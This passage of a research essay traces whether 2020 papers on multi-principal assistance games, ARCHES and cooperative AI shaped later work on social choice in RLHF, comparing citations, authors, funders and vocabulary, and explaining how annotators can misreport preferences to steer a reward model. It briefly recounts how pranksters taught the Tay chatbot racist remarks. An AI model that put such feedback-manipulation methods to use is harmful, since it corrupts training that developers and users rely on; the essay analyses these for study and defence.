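| Dai and Fleisig | 2024 | Conceptual comparison | 30 | none | – |
| Ge and colleagues | 2024 | Theory | 32 | none | – |
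| Qiu | 2024 | Theory | about 40 | none | – |
| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | 2025 | Theory with a small experiment | about 55 | none | – |

Like Conitzer and colleagues' paper, the maximal lottery paper does not cite work by one of its own co-authors. It cites neither *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* nor the *Nature* comment, though Kate Larson co-wrote all three.

If all six teams had drawn on a 2020 document and each had a 30 percent chance of citing it, the chance that none would cite it is $0.7^6$, or about 12 percent. That figure makes the missing citations look like stronger evidence than they are, because the two latest papers cite several of the others and could have repeated their omissions. The first four appeared between October 2023 and May 2024. Ge and colleagues, who worked on theirs throughout that period, call the other papers independent and concurrent. Counting only those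 four gives about 24 percent.

Some of the papers also have an indirect link to the 2020 documents. Four of the six cite Siththaranjan and colleagues, who cite the July paper. These four citations are mostly for the Borda theorem, which does not come from the July paper. Conitzer and colleagues also cite Siththaranjan and colleagues for the risk that annotators misreport strategically, but that point relied on Dummett, not the July paper. Qiu cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite three of the 2020 documents, but only in a list of conceptual work on social choice and alignment.

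The one direct citation elsewhere in this literature is in a textbook on RLHF by Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which cites the work on multi-principal assistance games. Textbooks aim to cover their subject, so this citation is weaker evidence of influence than one in a paper that builds on the work.

Researchers could have arrived at the problem of several principals without reading the 2020 documents, just as others separately found the equation behind the Borda theorem. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace that equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and report that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and later Lester Ford, each rediscovered it independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues then restated the Borda theorem for RLHF.

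## Was the problem of dishonest feedback inherited from 2020 or found again?

People may misreport their preferences to steer an AI system that serves a group. This was the central problem in the two assistance game papers, and RLHF researchers raised it again from 2023 on. The idea is specific enough to trace from paper to paper by comparing what each team proved and whom they credited.

### How two annotators can overrule three

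Suppose five annotators judge three outputs. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If developers pool the comparisons, the reward model follows the Borda count, which here is an output's average win rate against all three outputs, counting its comparison with itself as one half. A beats B for three of the five annotators and beats C for all of them, so its score is (0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.70. B's score is (0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.63. A language model that always gives the top-scoring output will give A.

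The two annotators who prefer B now claim that their ranking is B, C, A. B's score stays at 0.63, but A beats C only three times out of five and falls to 0.57, so B wins although a majority prefers A.

The two people have to coordinate their lie, because A and B tie if only one of them lies. Both also need to know roughly how the other three will answer. Those three can retaliate by claiming to rank the options A, C, B. A then wins again with 0.57, and C comes second with 0.50, ahead of B, although all five people actually like C least.

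### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Switching to another voting rule does not remove the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that turn people's rankings into a single winner. They proved that if people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is a dictatorship, where one particular person's favourite always wins. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to misreport, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. But somebody then has to choose which two options people vote on.

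In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule can be honest only if it is a lottery over two types of rule: "duples", which can only pick one of two fixed options, and "unilateral" rules, which let one person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries. The best-known honest rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person's ballot and follows it. For the five annotators, it picks A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The two who prefer B cannot improve on this by lying, since their ballots matter only when drawn, and an honest ballot then gets them B.

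### The bandit game: lying costs turns

In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues applied these theorems to robots that learn from demonstrations. Each person first does the task in their own way and earns a reward from it. The robot then infers what everyone wants and acts for the group. A person's total reward is a weighted average of the reward from their own demonstration, with weight $\alpha$, and the reward from what the robot does afterwards, with weight $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, Gibbard's results carry over, with the robot's possible courses of action as the options.

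To look for a way around this problem, they studied a simpler game. Several people choose among the same $M$ options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm pays each person a fixed amount that only that person knows, and every person's amounts add up to 1. Each person first pulls arms for $T$ turns. The robot sees which arms they pull but not what they earn. It then makes one choice, aiming for the highest total payoff.

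This is hard even if everyone is honest. Suppose three arms give one person rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and give another 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever pulls it. With a single person, the robot could copy what that person does.

The game does penalize lying, because a liar has to use turns on worse arms. Suppose the robot counts each person's most-pulled arm as their vote and chooses the arm with the most votes. If someone's best arm gives a reward of 0.6 and their second-best gives 0.4, they can cast a false vote only by using at least half of their turns on other arms, losing at least 0.2 each time. Over seven turns they lose at least 0.8, and the robot's one choice can't be worth more than 0.6 to them, so they never gain by lying. In general, the vote is honest if $T > 2C/\varepsilon$, where everyone's best arm gives a reward below $C$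 and beats their next best by more than $\varepsilon$. The calculation treats other people's pulls as fixed. The rule also gives little protection against people who are nearly indifferent between two arms, since they lose almost nothing by pretending.

Having each person pull an arm even once reduces the incentive to lie somewhat. Suppose three people vote on three arms, which are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the first person, and the other two vote for the second and third arms. If a vote is only an announcement, the first person does better by lying, because an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second arm secures 0.4. If voting means pulling the arm and receiving its payoff, honesty yields 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues report in the December paper that demonstrating cuts the share of payoff combinations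 open to manipulation from 1/3 to 1/9. The July version gives 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but working through the geometry confirms the December figures.

They also designed a procedure that gets people to reveal their whole rankings. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, so people work down their lists. An option earns one point for each first choice, half a point for each second choice and a third of a point for each third choice. The robot may stop at any moment, so nobody gains by saving the best for later. At the end, it picks an option with probability proportional to its points. In the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the procedure's total by a factor that grows a little faster than the square root of the number of options.

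### The collegial mechanism and its assumptions

The December paper begins by showing that an effective lie is easy to find. Suppose a robot matches the average number of times people visit a place. One person visits twice, and another wants the robot to visit six times. If the second person honestly visits six times, the average is four, but ten visits bring it to six. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find the best lie of this kind in polynomial time. The amount of computation therefore doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against such lies.

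Their remedy is to make people's own work matter more. Person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(\text{what the robot does}),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight that people put on the direct results of their demonstration. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$ (here a limit on rewards, not the number of arms), honesty is everyone's best strategy whenever $\beta > M$. A dishonest demonstration loses at least 1, multiplied by $\beta$, and the robot can't give back more than $M$. For other rewards the condition is $\beta > M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. If $M$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.2, people's own work has to count more than five times as much as the robot's for the game to be "collegial" enough.

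The result holds for any rule the robot might use, but its conditions are demanding. Fickinger and colleagues define $M$ as a limit on the reward for a single step. For tasks with many steps, the argument needs a limit on the reward for the whole task, which makes the condition much harder to meet. In their simulated grid world, the strategic person became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. Even an honest demonstration shows only what someone likes best, so the robot may still miss the compromise that serves everyone.

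They considered the two usual ways around Gibbard's theorem and rejected both. One is to assume that preferences are single-peaked, but they thought the goals behind real tasks were too varied for that. The other is to use payments, which they did not want between users and the system.

Their real-world example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for its sender.

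Paid annotators are closer to the pranksters than to the colleagues. They normally earn the same fee whichever chatbot answer they mark as better, so $\beta$ is about zero and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. Users who choose between two answers to their own question have slightly more at stake, because they then have to use the answer. Anyone adapting the collegial mechanism to RLHF would have to start from this difference.

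### A remark about the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues mention in their abstract, as a key implication of the Borda theorem, that annotators have an incentive to misreport. In the body of the paper, they give the point one sentence and credit it to Dummett. They do not measure the problem or propose an alternative that elicits honest feedback, so they do not discuss what such an alternative would sacrifice.

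Dummett's article is titled "The Borda count and agenda manipulation". Agenda manipulation usually means changing which options people vote on, not lying about one's ranking. The July paper would have been the closer source for lying, but Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't need it. They had proved that pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, and it was already known that the Borda count can give voters an incentive to lie. Judging by the citations, the idea came from voting theory.

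*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives them more credit than this, saying that they formalised annotators' incentive to steer a model. But Fickinger and colleagues had already formalised the same incentive in 2020, for demonstrations instead of comparisons.

### Strategyproof RLHF

Among these papers, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first to treat dishonest comparisons fully. In its model, $k$ labellers each compare a fixed set of $n$ pairs of answers. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and a dishonest labeller makes comparisons as if their weights were different. The developers want the highest average reward.

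They show that the methods of Zhong and colleagues and of Chakraborty and colleagues both reward lying. Suppose that answer $a$ scores ½ on each of two features, and answer $b$ scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, and the second labeller only about the second. The total reward is 1 for $a$ and ¾ for $b$, so a method that maximises the total picks $a$. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, $a$'s apparent total drops to ½. The method then picks $b$, and the first labeller gets ¾ instead of ½. In a more extreme example, one labeller pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, and the group loses almost all of its reward.

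They prove that any method under which labellers never gain by lying can, however much data it has, do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of labellers. Suppose four of five labellers get a reward of 1 from answer B and 0 from answer A, while the fifth gets 1 from A and slightly less from B. A method that always follows the fifth labeller picks A, which has an average reward of 0.2, although B averages nearly 1. The proof turns any RLHF method under which labellers never gain by lying into a voting rule with the same property. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must be a dictatorship or be limited to two options.

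For methods that use chance, they rely on Gibbard's 1978 theorem. They list only dictatorships and duples, whereas Fickinger and colleagues list unilateral rules and duples. Tossing a coin between one labeller's top two answers also gives labellers no reason to lie, but it is neither a dictatorship nor a duple, so this half of the proof needs a further argument.

Their own method falls slightly short of guaranteeing honest feedback. It estimates each labeller's weights and takes the median for each feature, an approach that Hervé Moulin analysed in 1980. Suppose the five weights on one feature are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If the last labeller reports 800, the average rises from 4 to about 162, but the median stays at 3. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

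A labeller can still gain a little by lying, because a small error in the estimates may flip the sign of a median. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The method approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons both increase, though adding labellers without adding comparisons can make the guarantee worse. All of this depends on a model being able to raise or lower each feature independently of the others, but in real text a more detailed answer is usually also longer.

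Kleine Buening and colleagues list 31 references, including articles by Gibbard (1973 and 1978), Satterthwaite and Moulin, but none of the 2020 documents. Their paper overlaps heavily with the July paper, since both apply the same theorem to a learning system with several principals who may lie, but the solutions differ. Kleine Buening and colleagues also reject payments as impractical, but they get around the theorem by limiting the kinds of problem they consider, which the December paper had ruled out too. A team that knew the December paper would probably have replied to its objection. They also never use the idea that lying could have a downside for the liar. Most likely, they found the problem again, with the help of voting theory.

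They do have an indirect link to 2020 through Siththaranjan and colleagues, whom they cite for the point that annotators may misreport their preferences under the Borda count. This is the strongest second-hand link so far because Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper contains the right idea, but it credits that idea to Dummett.

The July paper and Kleine Buening and colleagues both print the subtitle of *Econometrica* with a lowercase "j" in "journal" for Gibbard's 1973 article and a capital for his 1978 one. Both teams probably exported the entries from the same database, so this match is weaker evidence of copying than the misprinted textbook title, which showed that one list came from another.

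### Two successors from 2026

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside how to estimate preferences and ask which rules for combining them are honest. They model a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, and measure the average value of its choices to each person. They prove that a rule is honest exactly when it gives each person their favourite from a menu of possible outcomes that they cannot change. One such rule takes a separate vote on every question and counts only which side each person is on, so exaggeration has no effect. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single model can usually reproduce it on average.

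Using random dictatorship to get honest feedback can lead to arbitrarily large losses, for instance when a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. This pattern did not arise in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the loss there was limited.

They also prove that pooled RLHF itself gives annotators no reason to lie if they make no random errors in choosing answers and if the questions the model gets in use match those in training. Lying can still help in the example of the five annotators because the model there uses the scores differently. When the two annotators lie, A's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.57, C's rises from 0.17 to 0.30 and B's doesn't change. A model that always gives the top-scoring answer will switch to B, while one that chooses at random in line with its scores will replace some A answers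 with C answers, which the liars like even less. How much a lie helps the liars therefore depends on how strongly developers optimize the model for high scores. If annotators do make random errors, pooled RLHF is again open to manipulation.

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare their results with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. They also cite a 1977 paper by Gibbard and work from 1990 on by Salvador Barberà and others. Their roughly 35 references include none of the 2020 documents.

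The other successor, *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), belongs to a line of work older than all of these. It studies "strategyproof" methods, which fit a formula to people's reports in such a way that no one can gain by lying. A store manager who knows that head office predicts demand from managers' requests has a reason to exaggerate, and managers at the clothing chain Zara often did when popular items were scarce. The paper proves that the best strategyproof method without randomness can have up to $d+1$ times the smallest possible squared error, where $d$ is the number of coefficients in the formula. For a single constant, this means using the median instead of the mean and accepting up to twice the squared error. The paper traces the subject to a 2004 paper by Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña and a 2010 paper by Ofer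 Dekel and others, so researchers were studying people who lie to a learning algorithm well before the assistance game papers. It mentions strategyproof RLHF only as one example of a wider concern.

| Work | What people can falsify | How honesty pays | Price of honesty | Main sources for the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickinger and colleagues, July 2020 | demonstrations | lying uses up the liar's own turns | grows with the number of options | Gibbard |
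| Fickinger and colleagues, December 2020 | demonstrations | people earn most of the reward themselves | people must do much of the work | Gibbard |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | comparisons | no method proposed | not studied | Dummett |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2025 | comparisons | median of the estimated weights (approximate) | up to $k$ times worse for strict honesty | Gibbard, Satterthwaite, Moulin |
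| Wojtowicz and colleagues, 2026 | stated preferences | a vote on each question, or a random person's choice | no upper limit for random dictatorship | Gibbard, Barberà |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | numerical reports | weighted absolute errors | up to $d+1$ times the squared error | Perote and Perote-Peña, Dekel, Moulin |

### Common ancestors

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places strategyproof RLHF in another family, with schemes that pay people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. It dates those schemes to 2004 and 2005. A researcher could therefore reach the problem from at least three older sources (voting theory, regression and economics) without reading anything from 2020.

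The assistance game papers drew on some of the same sources. The July paper takes its worst-case bound for whole rankings from a 2015 article on voting co-written by Ariel Procaccia, who also co-wrote the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues. The December paper cites a handbook of computational social choice that Procaccia co-edited with Vincent Conitzer, and an article by Conitzer on what happens when lying is costly. Conitzer later led the position paper on social choice and RLHF. The 2026 paper is therefore better described as drawing separately on voting theory than as building on the assistance games. Only Siththaranjan and colleagues remain a serious candidate for having inherited the problem, and the evidence is that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers.

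## What do shared authors, funders and vocabulary add to the record?

Fourteen people wrote the four 2020 documents, and several of them went on to study language models. They brought what they knew to that work, whether or not their next papers cited the earlier documents. Author lists can therefore show contact that reference lists omit. So can acknowledgements, which record who commented on a draft and who funded the work. Shared vocabulary may also point to a source, but it is the weakest of these clues because words spread so easily.

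### The same people on both sides

Five people are the clearest links.

| Person | 2020 document | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | both assistance game papers | Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023; a 2023 survey of RLHF's problems |
| Stuart Russell | both assistance game papers | Conitzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| David Krueger | ARCHES | the same 2023 survey |
| Tantum Collins | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | a 2024 study of AI-mediated deliberation |
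| Kate Larson | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2025 |

The survey is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whose first author is Stephen Casper. In the deliberation study, published in *Science*, a language model wrote statements that the members of a discussion group could accept.

Earlier tables covered the full reference lists of 14 later papers. Three of the 14 share an author with a 2020 document (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Larson). One of those three cites a 2020 document, as does one of the other 11. The difference between one in three and one in 11 rests on only two citing papers. If shared authorship had no effect on citing, at least one of the two would still be among those three papers about 40 percent of the time.

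A shared author proves that someone on the later team knew the earlier work. Siththaranjan and colleagues had links to that work beyond Hadfield-Menell. Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw worked at Berkeley, where everyone who wrote the December assistance game paper had worked, and Laidlaw had written a paper with Russell in 2021. The simplest explanation for their citation of the July paper, a short piece about robots, is that a co-author remembered it. The citation is therefore better evidence that the team knew the July paper, but weaker evidence that the paper had spread, because it doesn't show that anyone outside the original circle had read it.

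Russell's case shows that a shared author may carry little over from one paper to another. Conitzer and colleagues discuss strategic feedback, the subject of both assistance game papers. In their example, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average is 5. By reporting 0, the third person pulls the average down to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median stays at 6 either way, so that person would have no reason to lie if the developer used the median.

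To support this passage, they cite Gibbard, Satterthwaite and Moulin, along with work by three of their own number (Conitzer, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit) on voters who know little about the other votes or the voting rule. They evidently had no objection to citing their own work, but they don't cite Russell's two papers on exactly this problem. They also write that researchers had so far done little to apply computational social choice to the alignment of "modern AI systems". In the December paper, Fickinger and colleagues, including Russell, had said that they "establish a strong connection" between computational social choice and the alignment problem with several principals. The two statements may be consistent if "modern" excludes the December paper, whose ideas were tested in a small simulated grid. Perhaps Russell didn't think the papers relevant to language models, or perhaps none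 of the 12 authors thought to add them. In either case, having an author in common was not enough to bring the 2020 work into the discussion.

The two sides overlap most in the survey. By the middle of 2023, Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the assistance game papers, had worked on it with people who co-wrote three later papers: Siththaranjan, Rachel Freedman (on the paper by Conitzer and colleagues) and Micah Carroll (on the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues). But many pairs among the survey's 32 authors may never have exchanged a message, so it is weaker evidence of contact than a paper with three authors.

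Andrew Critch did not write any of the later papers, but Sorensen and colleagues cite one work of his, a 2020 ethics benchmark that he co-wrote with six others within months of ARCHES. The citation does not show whether they had read anything else by him.

Chance alone would produce some shared names. The 14 later papers have about 70 author places between them. If those places had been filled at random from a pool of 1,000 researchers that included the 14 authors from 2020, about one would have gone to a 2020 author. With a pool of 300, about three would have, which matches the actual number. Nobody knows the true size of the pool, but a few hundred is a reasonable guess for the number of people who were working on both alignment and collective decisions by 2024. If the pool was all of machine learning, three shared names would be a remarkable coincidence. The overlap therefore suggests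 that the two sets of papers came partly from one community, but it doesn't show that the earlier papers led to the later ones.

A shared campus is even weaker evidence of a connection. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig were also at Berkeley when they wrote their comparison of RLHF with voting, but it cites none of the four documents.

### Who thanked whom

Acknowledgements show that the 2020 groups were closer than their citations suggest. In ARCHES, Critch thanks 18 people, including Russell, for uninterrupted conversations about existential risk that each lasted at least three hours. Critch and Krueger also received comments on the text from Allan Dafoe, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch in their cooperative AI agenda. The first draft of that agenda dates from August 2019, ten months before ARCHES came out, so the two groups were probably discussing each other's projects while they wrote.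 The only citation that reflects this contact is the agenda's footnote about ARCHES.

The two groups knew each other and discussed their work directly, yet they wrote documents with different vocabularies and different central problems. If direct discussion had so little visible effect, a more distant connection between a 2020 author and a 2024 team is weak evidence of influence.

The acknowledgements also name three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper that RLHF largely grew out of. Critch thanks Paul Christiano, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Jan Leike and Shane Legg. These thanks are evidence that the three influenced the 2020 documents. They are poor evidence that the documents influenced the three, although people who comment on a draft have usually read some of it.

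The most promising unrecorded route of influence is through DeepMind, the AI company where seven of the cooperative AI agenda's eight authors worked. In their pages on institutions, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and leave its design to an AI system. They thank the neuroscientists Matthew Botvinick and, with special emphasis, Christopher Summerfield for their input. Both later co-wrote the 2022 DeepMind study of AI-written consensus statements and, with Collins, the 2024 deliberation study.

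Both Sorensen and colleagues and Conitzer and colleagues cite the 2022 study as a precedent for their proposals, so discussions about cooperative AI at DeepMind may have influenced two of the best-known papers on pluralism through that study. The evidence that those discussions shaped the study is weak, because Summerfield and Botvinick advised on the agenda and may have been interested in group decisions before Dafoe was. Since an acknowledgement can't show whose interest came first, settling the question would need something like an email or an early project plan.

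Among the later papers, Siththaranjan and colleagues thank Ruiqi Zhong and Sam Toyer for comments. Conitzer and colleagues thank Aditi Raghunathan, their reviewers and all the participants in a workshop, without listing them. None of the people thanked by name in either paper wrote a 2020 document.

Links of this kind are very easy to find, because ARCHES and the cooperative AI agenda together thank about 50 people, and almost anyone who works on alignment must be a step or two from one of them. For example, Critch thanks Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis, Lawrence Chan and Russell, who co-wrote a 2020 paper with Freedman on assistance games with one human. Freedman later joined Conitzer's team, whose position paper on social choice cites the 2020 paper. Although these links connect ARCHES to the position paper, no idea specific to ARCHES appears in it.

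### The Berkeley workshop and other funding

The paper by Conitzer and colleagues grew out of a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, held at Berkeley in December 2023. A grant from Open Philanthropy made the workshop possible. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been one of the largest private funders of AI safety research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, also supported the workshop, as did the C3.ai Digital Transformation Institute and the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

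Critch in ARCHES, and Russell and Freedman in the 2024 paper with Conitzer and colleagues, listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI as their affiliation. So an institution that had been home to much of the 2020 work later helped bring together alignment researchers and voting theorists, which Conitzer and colleagues describe as "so far mostly disjoint communities". Four of the 2024 paper's 12 authors worked at Berkeley, two of them in its philosophy department.

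The workshop is good evidence of how this one paper came about, but it can't explain the whole literature, because work on the subject was already under way. Mishra had posted his paper on Arrow and Sen in October 2023, and Siththaranjan and colleagues posted theirs in the same month as the workshop. The paper that came out of the workshop also doesn't record what anyone said there, so it can't show whether Russell described assistance games to the voting theorists.

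Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge Open Philanthropy, which paid for Laidlaw's fellowship. Schmidt Sciences, a charity that funds scientific research, paid for Hadfield-Menell's. Such fellowships support a person, who then chooses the projects. Neither acknowledgement suggests that a funder asked for a paper on disagreement among annotators.

Of the 2020 papers, ARCHES, the cooperative AI agenda and the December paper do not name a funder. The nearest thing to a funding acknowledgement is their thanks for comments. Critch and Krueger thank Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also given the Center for Human-Compatible AI the large grant with which it started in 2016. Some of the work on both sides therefore has a common funder, but the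 acknowledgements alone do not show this.

A shared funder means less the more projects it supports. If Open Philanthropy had paid somebody on a third of all alignment teams, a third of the later papers would have a link to it even if none of their authors had heard of ARCHES. The funding link also overlaps with the ones already described. Russell's co-authorship, his centre's support for the workshop and Open Philanthropy's support for both largely reflect the same ties to Berkeley, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would overestimate the connection.

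The Cooperative AI Foundation has a more distinctive connection to 2020. It funds research in the field that Dafoe and colleagues proposed that year, and it uses the web address where they said the conversation would continue. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) acknowledges the foundation, along with a fellowship from the research organisation Principles of Intelligence. The foundation would probably not exist without the 2020 agenda, so this is the one case in which money from a 2020 project demonstrably reached a later paper on social choice and alignment.

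The paper itself has little to do with cooperation between people. Hollender and Kraiczy build on Ge and colleagues' finding that a simple reward model can rank two answers against the voters' unanimous preference. In Hollender and Kraiczy's setting, the voters are principles, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, each used to pick the better of two answers. They argue that unanimity is more realistic among a handful of principles than among many human raters, who will rarely all agree. They prove that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. It disappears in an idealised case where the vectors of difference between the answers compared in training cover every direction evenly and all have the same length.

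Their 35 references include none of the 2020 documents. They cite the maximal lottery paper that Larson co-wrote, but only to connect two methods for choosing among answers. Funding links the 2020 agenda to this paper, but the paper contains nothing from the agenda.

Most of the literature did not depend on these funders. Sorensen and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues name American defence and science agencies in their acknowledgements. Those agencies fund a great deal of computer science, so their support doesn't rule out contact with AI safety researchers. But a shared safety funder can't account for these three papers, which are among the most prominent.

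### What the word "principal" can show

The phrase "multi-principal assistance game" comes from the 2020 papers, but economists already used "principal" for someone who hires or instructs an agent, and had studied cases with several principals decades earlier. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, traces the problem to a 1982 article by Roger Myerson that has a section entitled "Equilibria among Several Principals". Economists have also studied "common agency", in which several principals share one agent, since at least the 1980s.

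In Myerson's example, two teams compete, each with a principal and one member who has private information. The principals want their members to report it honestly. Whether a member benefits from honesty depends on the other team's arrangements, and a tiny change there can suddenly make lying worthwhile, so the game may have no stable outcome. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, a stable outcome exists if members are allowed to gain up to $\varepsilon$ on average by lying, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

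*Principal-agent problem with multiple principals* (Hu, Ren and Yang, 2019), another example from just before the 2020 documents, studies one worker and several employers. The worker serves one employer at a time and decides when to switch, while the employers compete by offering wages and a final payment. The problem becomes easier to solve when the number of employers grows without limit, because each employer no longer has to plan for the worker's return. Hu and colleagues contrast their model with one from 2018 in which an agent works for several principals at once.

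These models have the same kinds of parties as an assistance game, but the parties behave in nearly opposite ways. The economists' agent has interests of its own, may hide information or effort, and has to be paid to cooperate. In the game that Fickinger and colleagues define, the robot's only objective is to maximise the combined reward of the people it serves, but the principals may hide what they want. The number of principals and agents can also differ. Myerson's example has two principals with one agent each, so in the terms of ARCHES it is a multi/multi problem.

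A later paper that says "multiple principals" could thus have taken the phrase from economics, as LaCroix did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the July paper when they write of "multiple human principals", which removes the doubt, but the phrase adds little to the evidence of the citation.

The people who might have been expected to keep the 2020 terms mostly dropped them. Hadfield-Menell's later paper refers to annotators and hidden context, and Russell's refers to evaluators and stakeholders. Critch and Krueger also use "stakeholder" to define their types of delegation, but the word is so common in policy and business writing that the match means almost nothing.

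"Delegation" is worse, because it has several meanings even within this small group of papers. For Critch and Krueger, people delegate tasks to AI systems. Dafoe and colleagues also list delegation, along with reputation, contracts and hardware, as a way to make commitments credible. Conitzer and colleagues use the verb for people who let others give feedback on their behalf, as in "liquid democracy", where voters can pass their votes to someone they trust. A search for the word would return all three papers and wrongly suggest a connection.

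The closest match in wording is between two section headings, "How Do We Navigate a Multiplicity of AIs?" in Conitzer and colleagues (2024) and "Multiplicity of stakeholders and systems" in ARCHES, where the multiplicity thesis appears. Both papers discuss what happens when there is more than one powerful system, but Critch and Krueger expect the extra systems to come from commerce and rivalry, while Conitzer and colleagues expect them to come from disagreement among the people served. "Multiplicity" is a common word among academics, so the match is probably a coincidence.

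A shared word is evidence that a paper drew on earlier work only to the extent that papers that did so use the word more often than papers that didn't. If half of all papers on this subject would say "stakeholder" whether or not they drew on ARCHES, finding the word is not evidence either way. By contrast, suppose that one in 20 papers that drew on ARCHES would use the label "multi/single delegation", and that only one in 10,000 of the others would come up with it independently. Finding the label would then multiply the odds that a paper drew on ARCHES by 500.

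A missing label, though, is very weak evidence that ARCHES did not influence a paper. Someone who put the chance of influence at 50 percent should lower it only to about 49 percent.

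## What do these papers cite instead, and would they exist without the 2020 documents?

Two works appear in the later papers' reference lists more often than any of the 2020 documents. One is by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, and the other is a survey by 32 researchers of what can go wrong with RLHF. Both explain why it is hard for one AI system to serve people who disagree, so someone who read either in 2023 would have learned about the problem without reading ARCHES.

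### Gabriel's fair principles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if somebody found that theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and the builders would be imposing it on them. He posted the article in January 2020, five months before ARCHES.

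Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to start from what people already share, such as human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But a right not to suffer violence doesn't settle most of a system's decisions, and broader rights, like a right to health care, have less support. Another is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist on safety, and might require AI to benefit the worst-off. The last is social choice theory. He doubts that any formula can combine everyone's preferences well, partly because of theorems like Arrow's, and has more hope for voting and public discussion, which can make a decision legitimate.

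Gabriel referred to these as approaches to "pluralistic value alignment" about four years before the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues. His phrase is much closer to the later field's name than the delegation vocabulary of ARCHES is. Sorensen and colleagues cite him, but "pluralism" is an old word in political philosophy, so the match doesn't prove that they took the name from him.

Mishra, Conitzer and colleagues, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Gabriel's article. It suited them better than ARCHES, in which Critch and Krueger deliberately avoided the question of what would benefit humanity as a whole. Gabriel calls an approach that only tries to avoid unsafe outcomes "minimalist" and argues that people may eventually need more. Anyone designing a chatbot for users who disagree about politics needs some view of what is fair to them.

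The article is also relevant to reward models. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so Gabriel expects it to fit utilitarian theories more easily than theories of rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. If he is right, developers who choose a training method also partly choose the values it can express.

The journal accepted the article in late August 2020, after ARCHES and the July assistance game paper had come out, but the published version cites neither. Gabriel had presented the work at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and he cites the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games with one human. So he was evidently in touch with people connected to the 2020 documents, but he wrote about the same problem in different terms.

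### What the RLHF survey added

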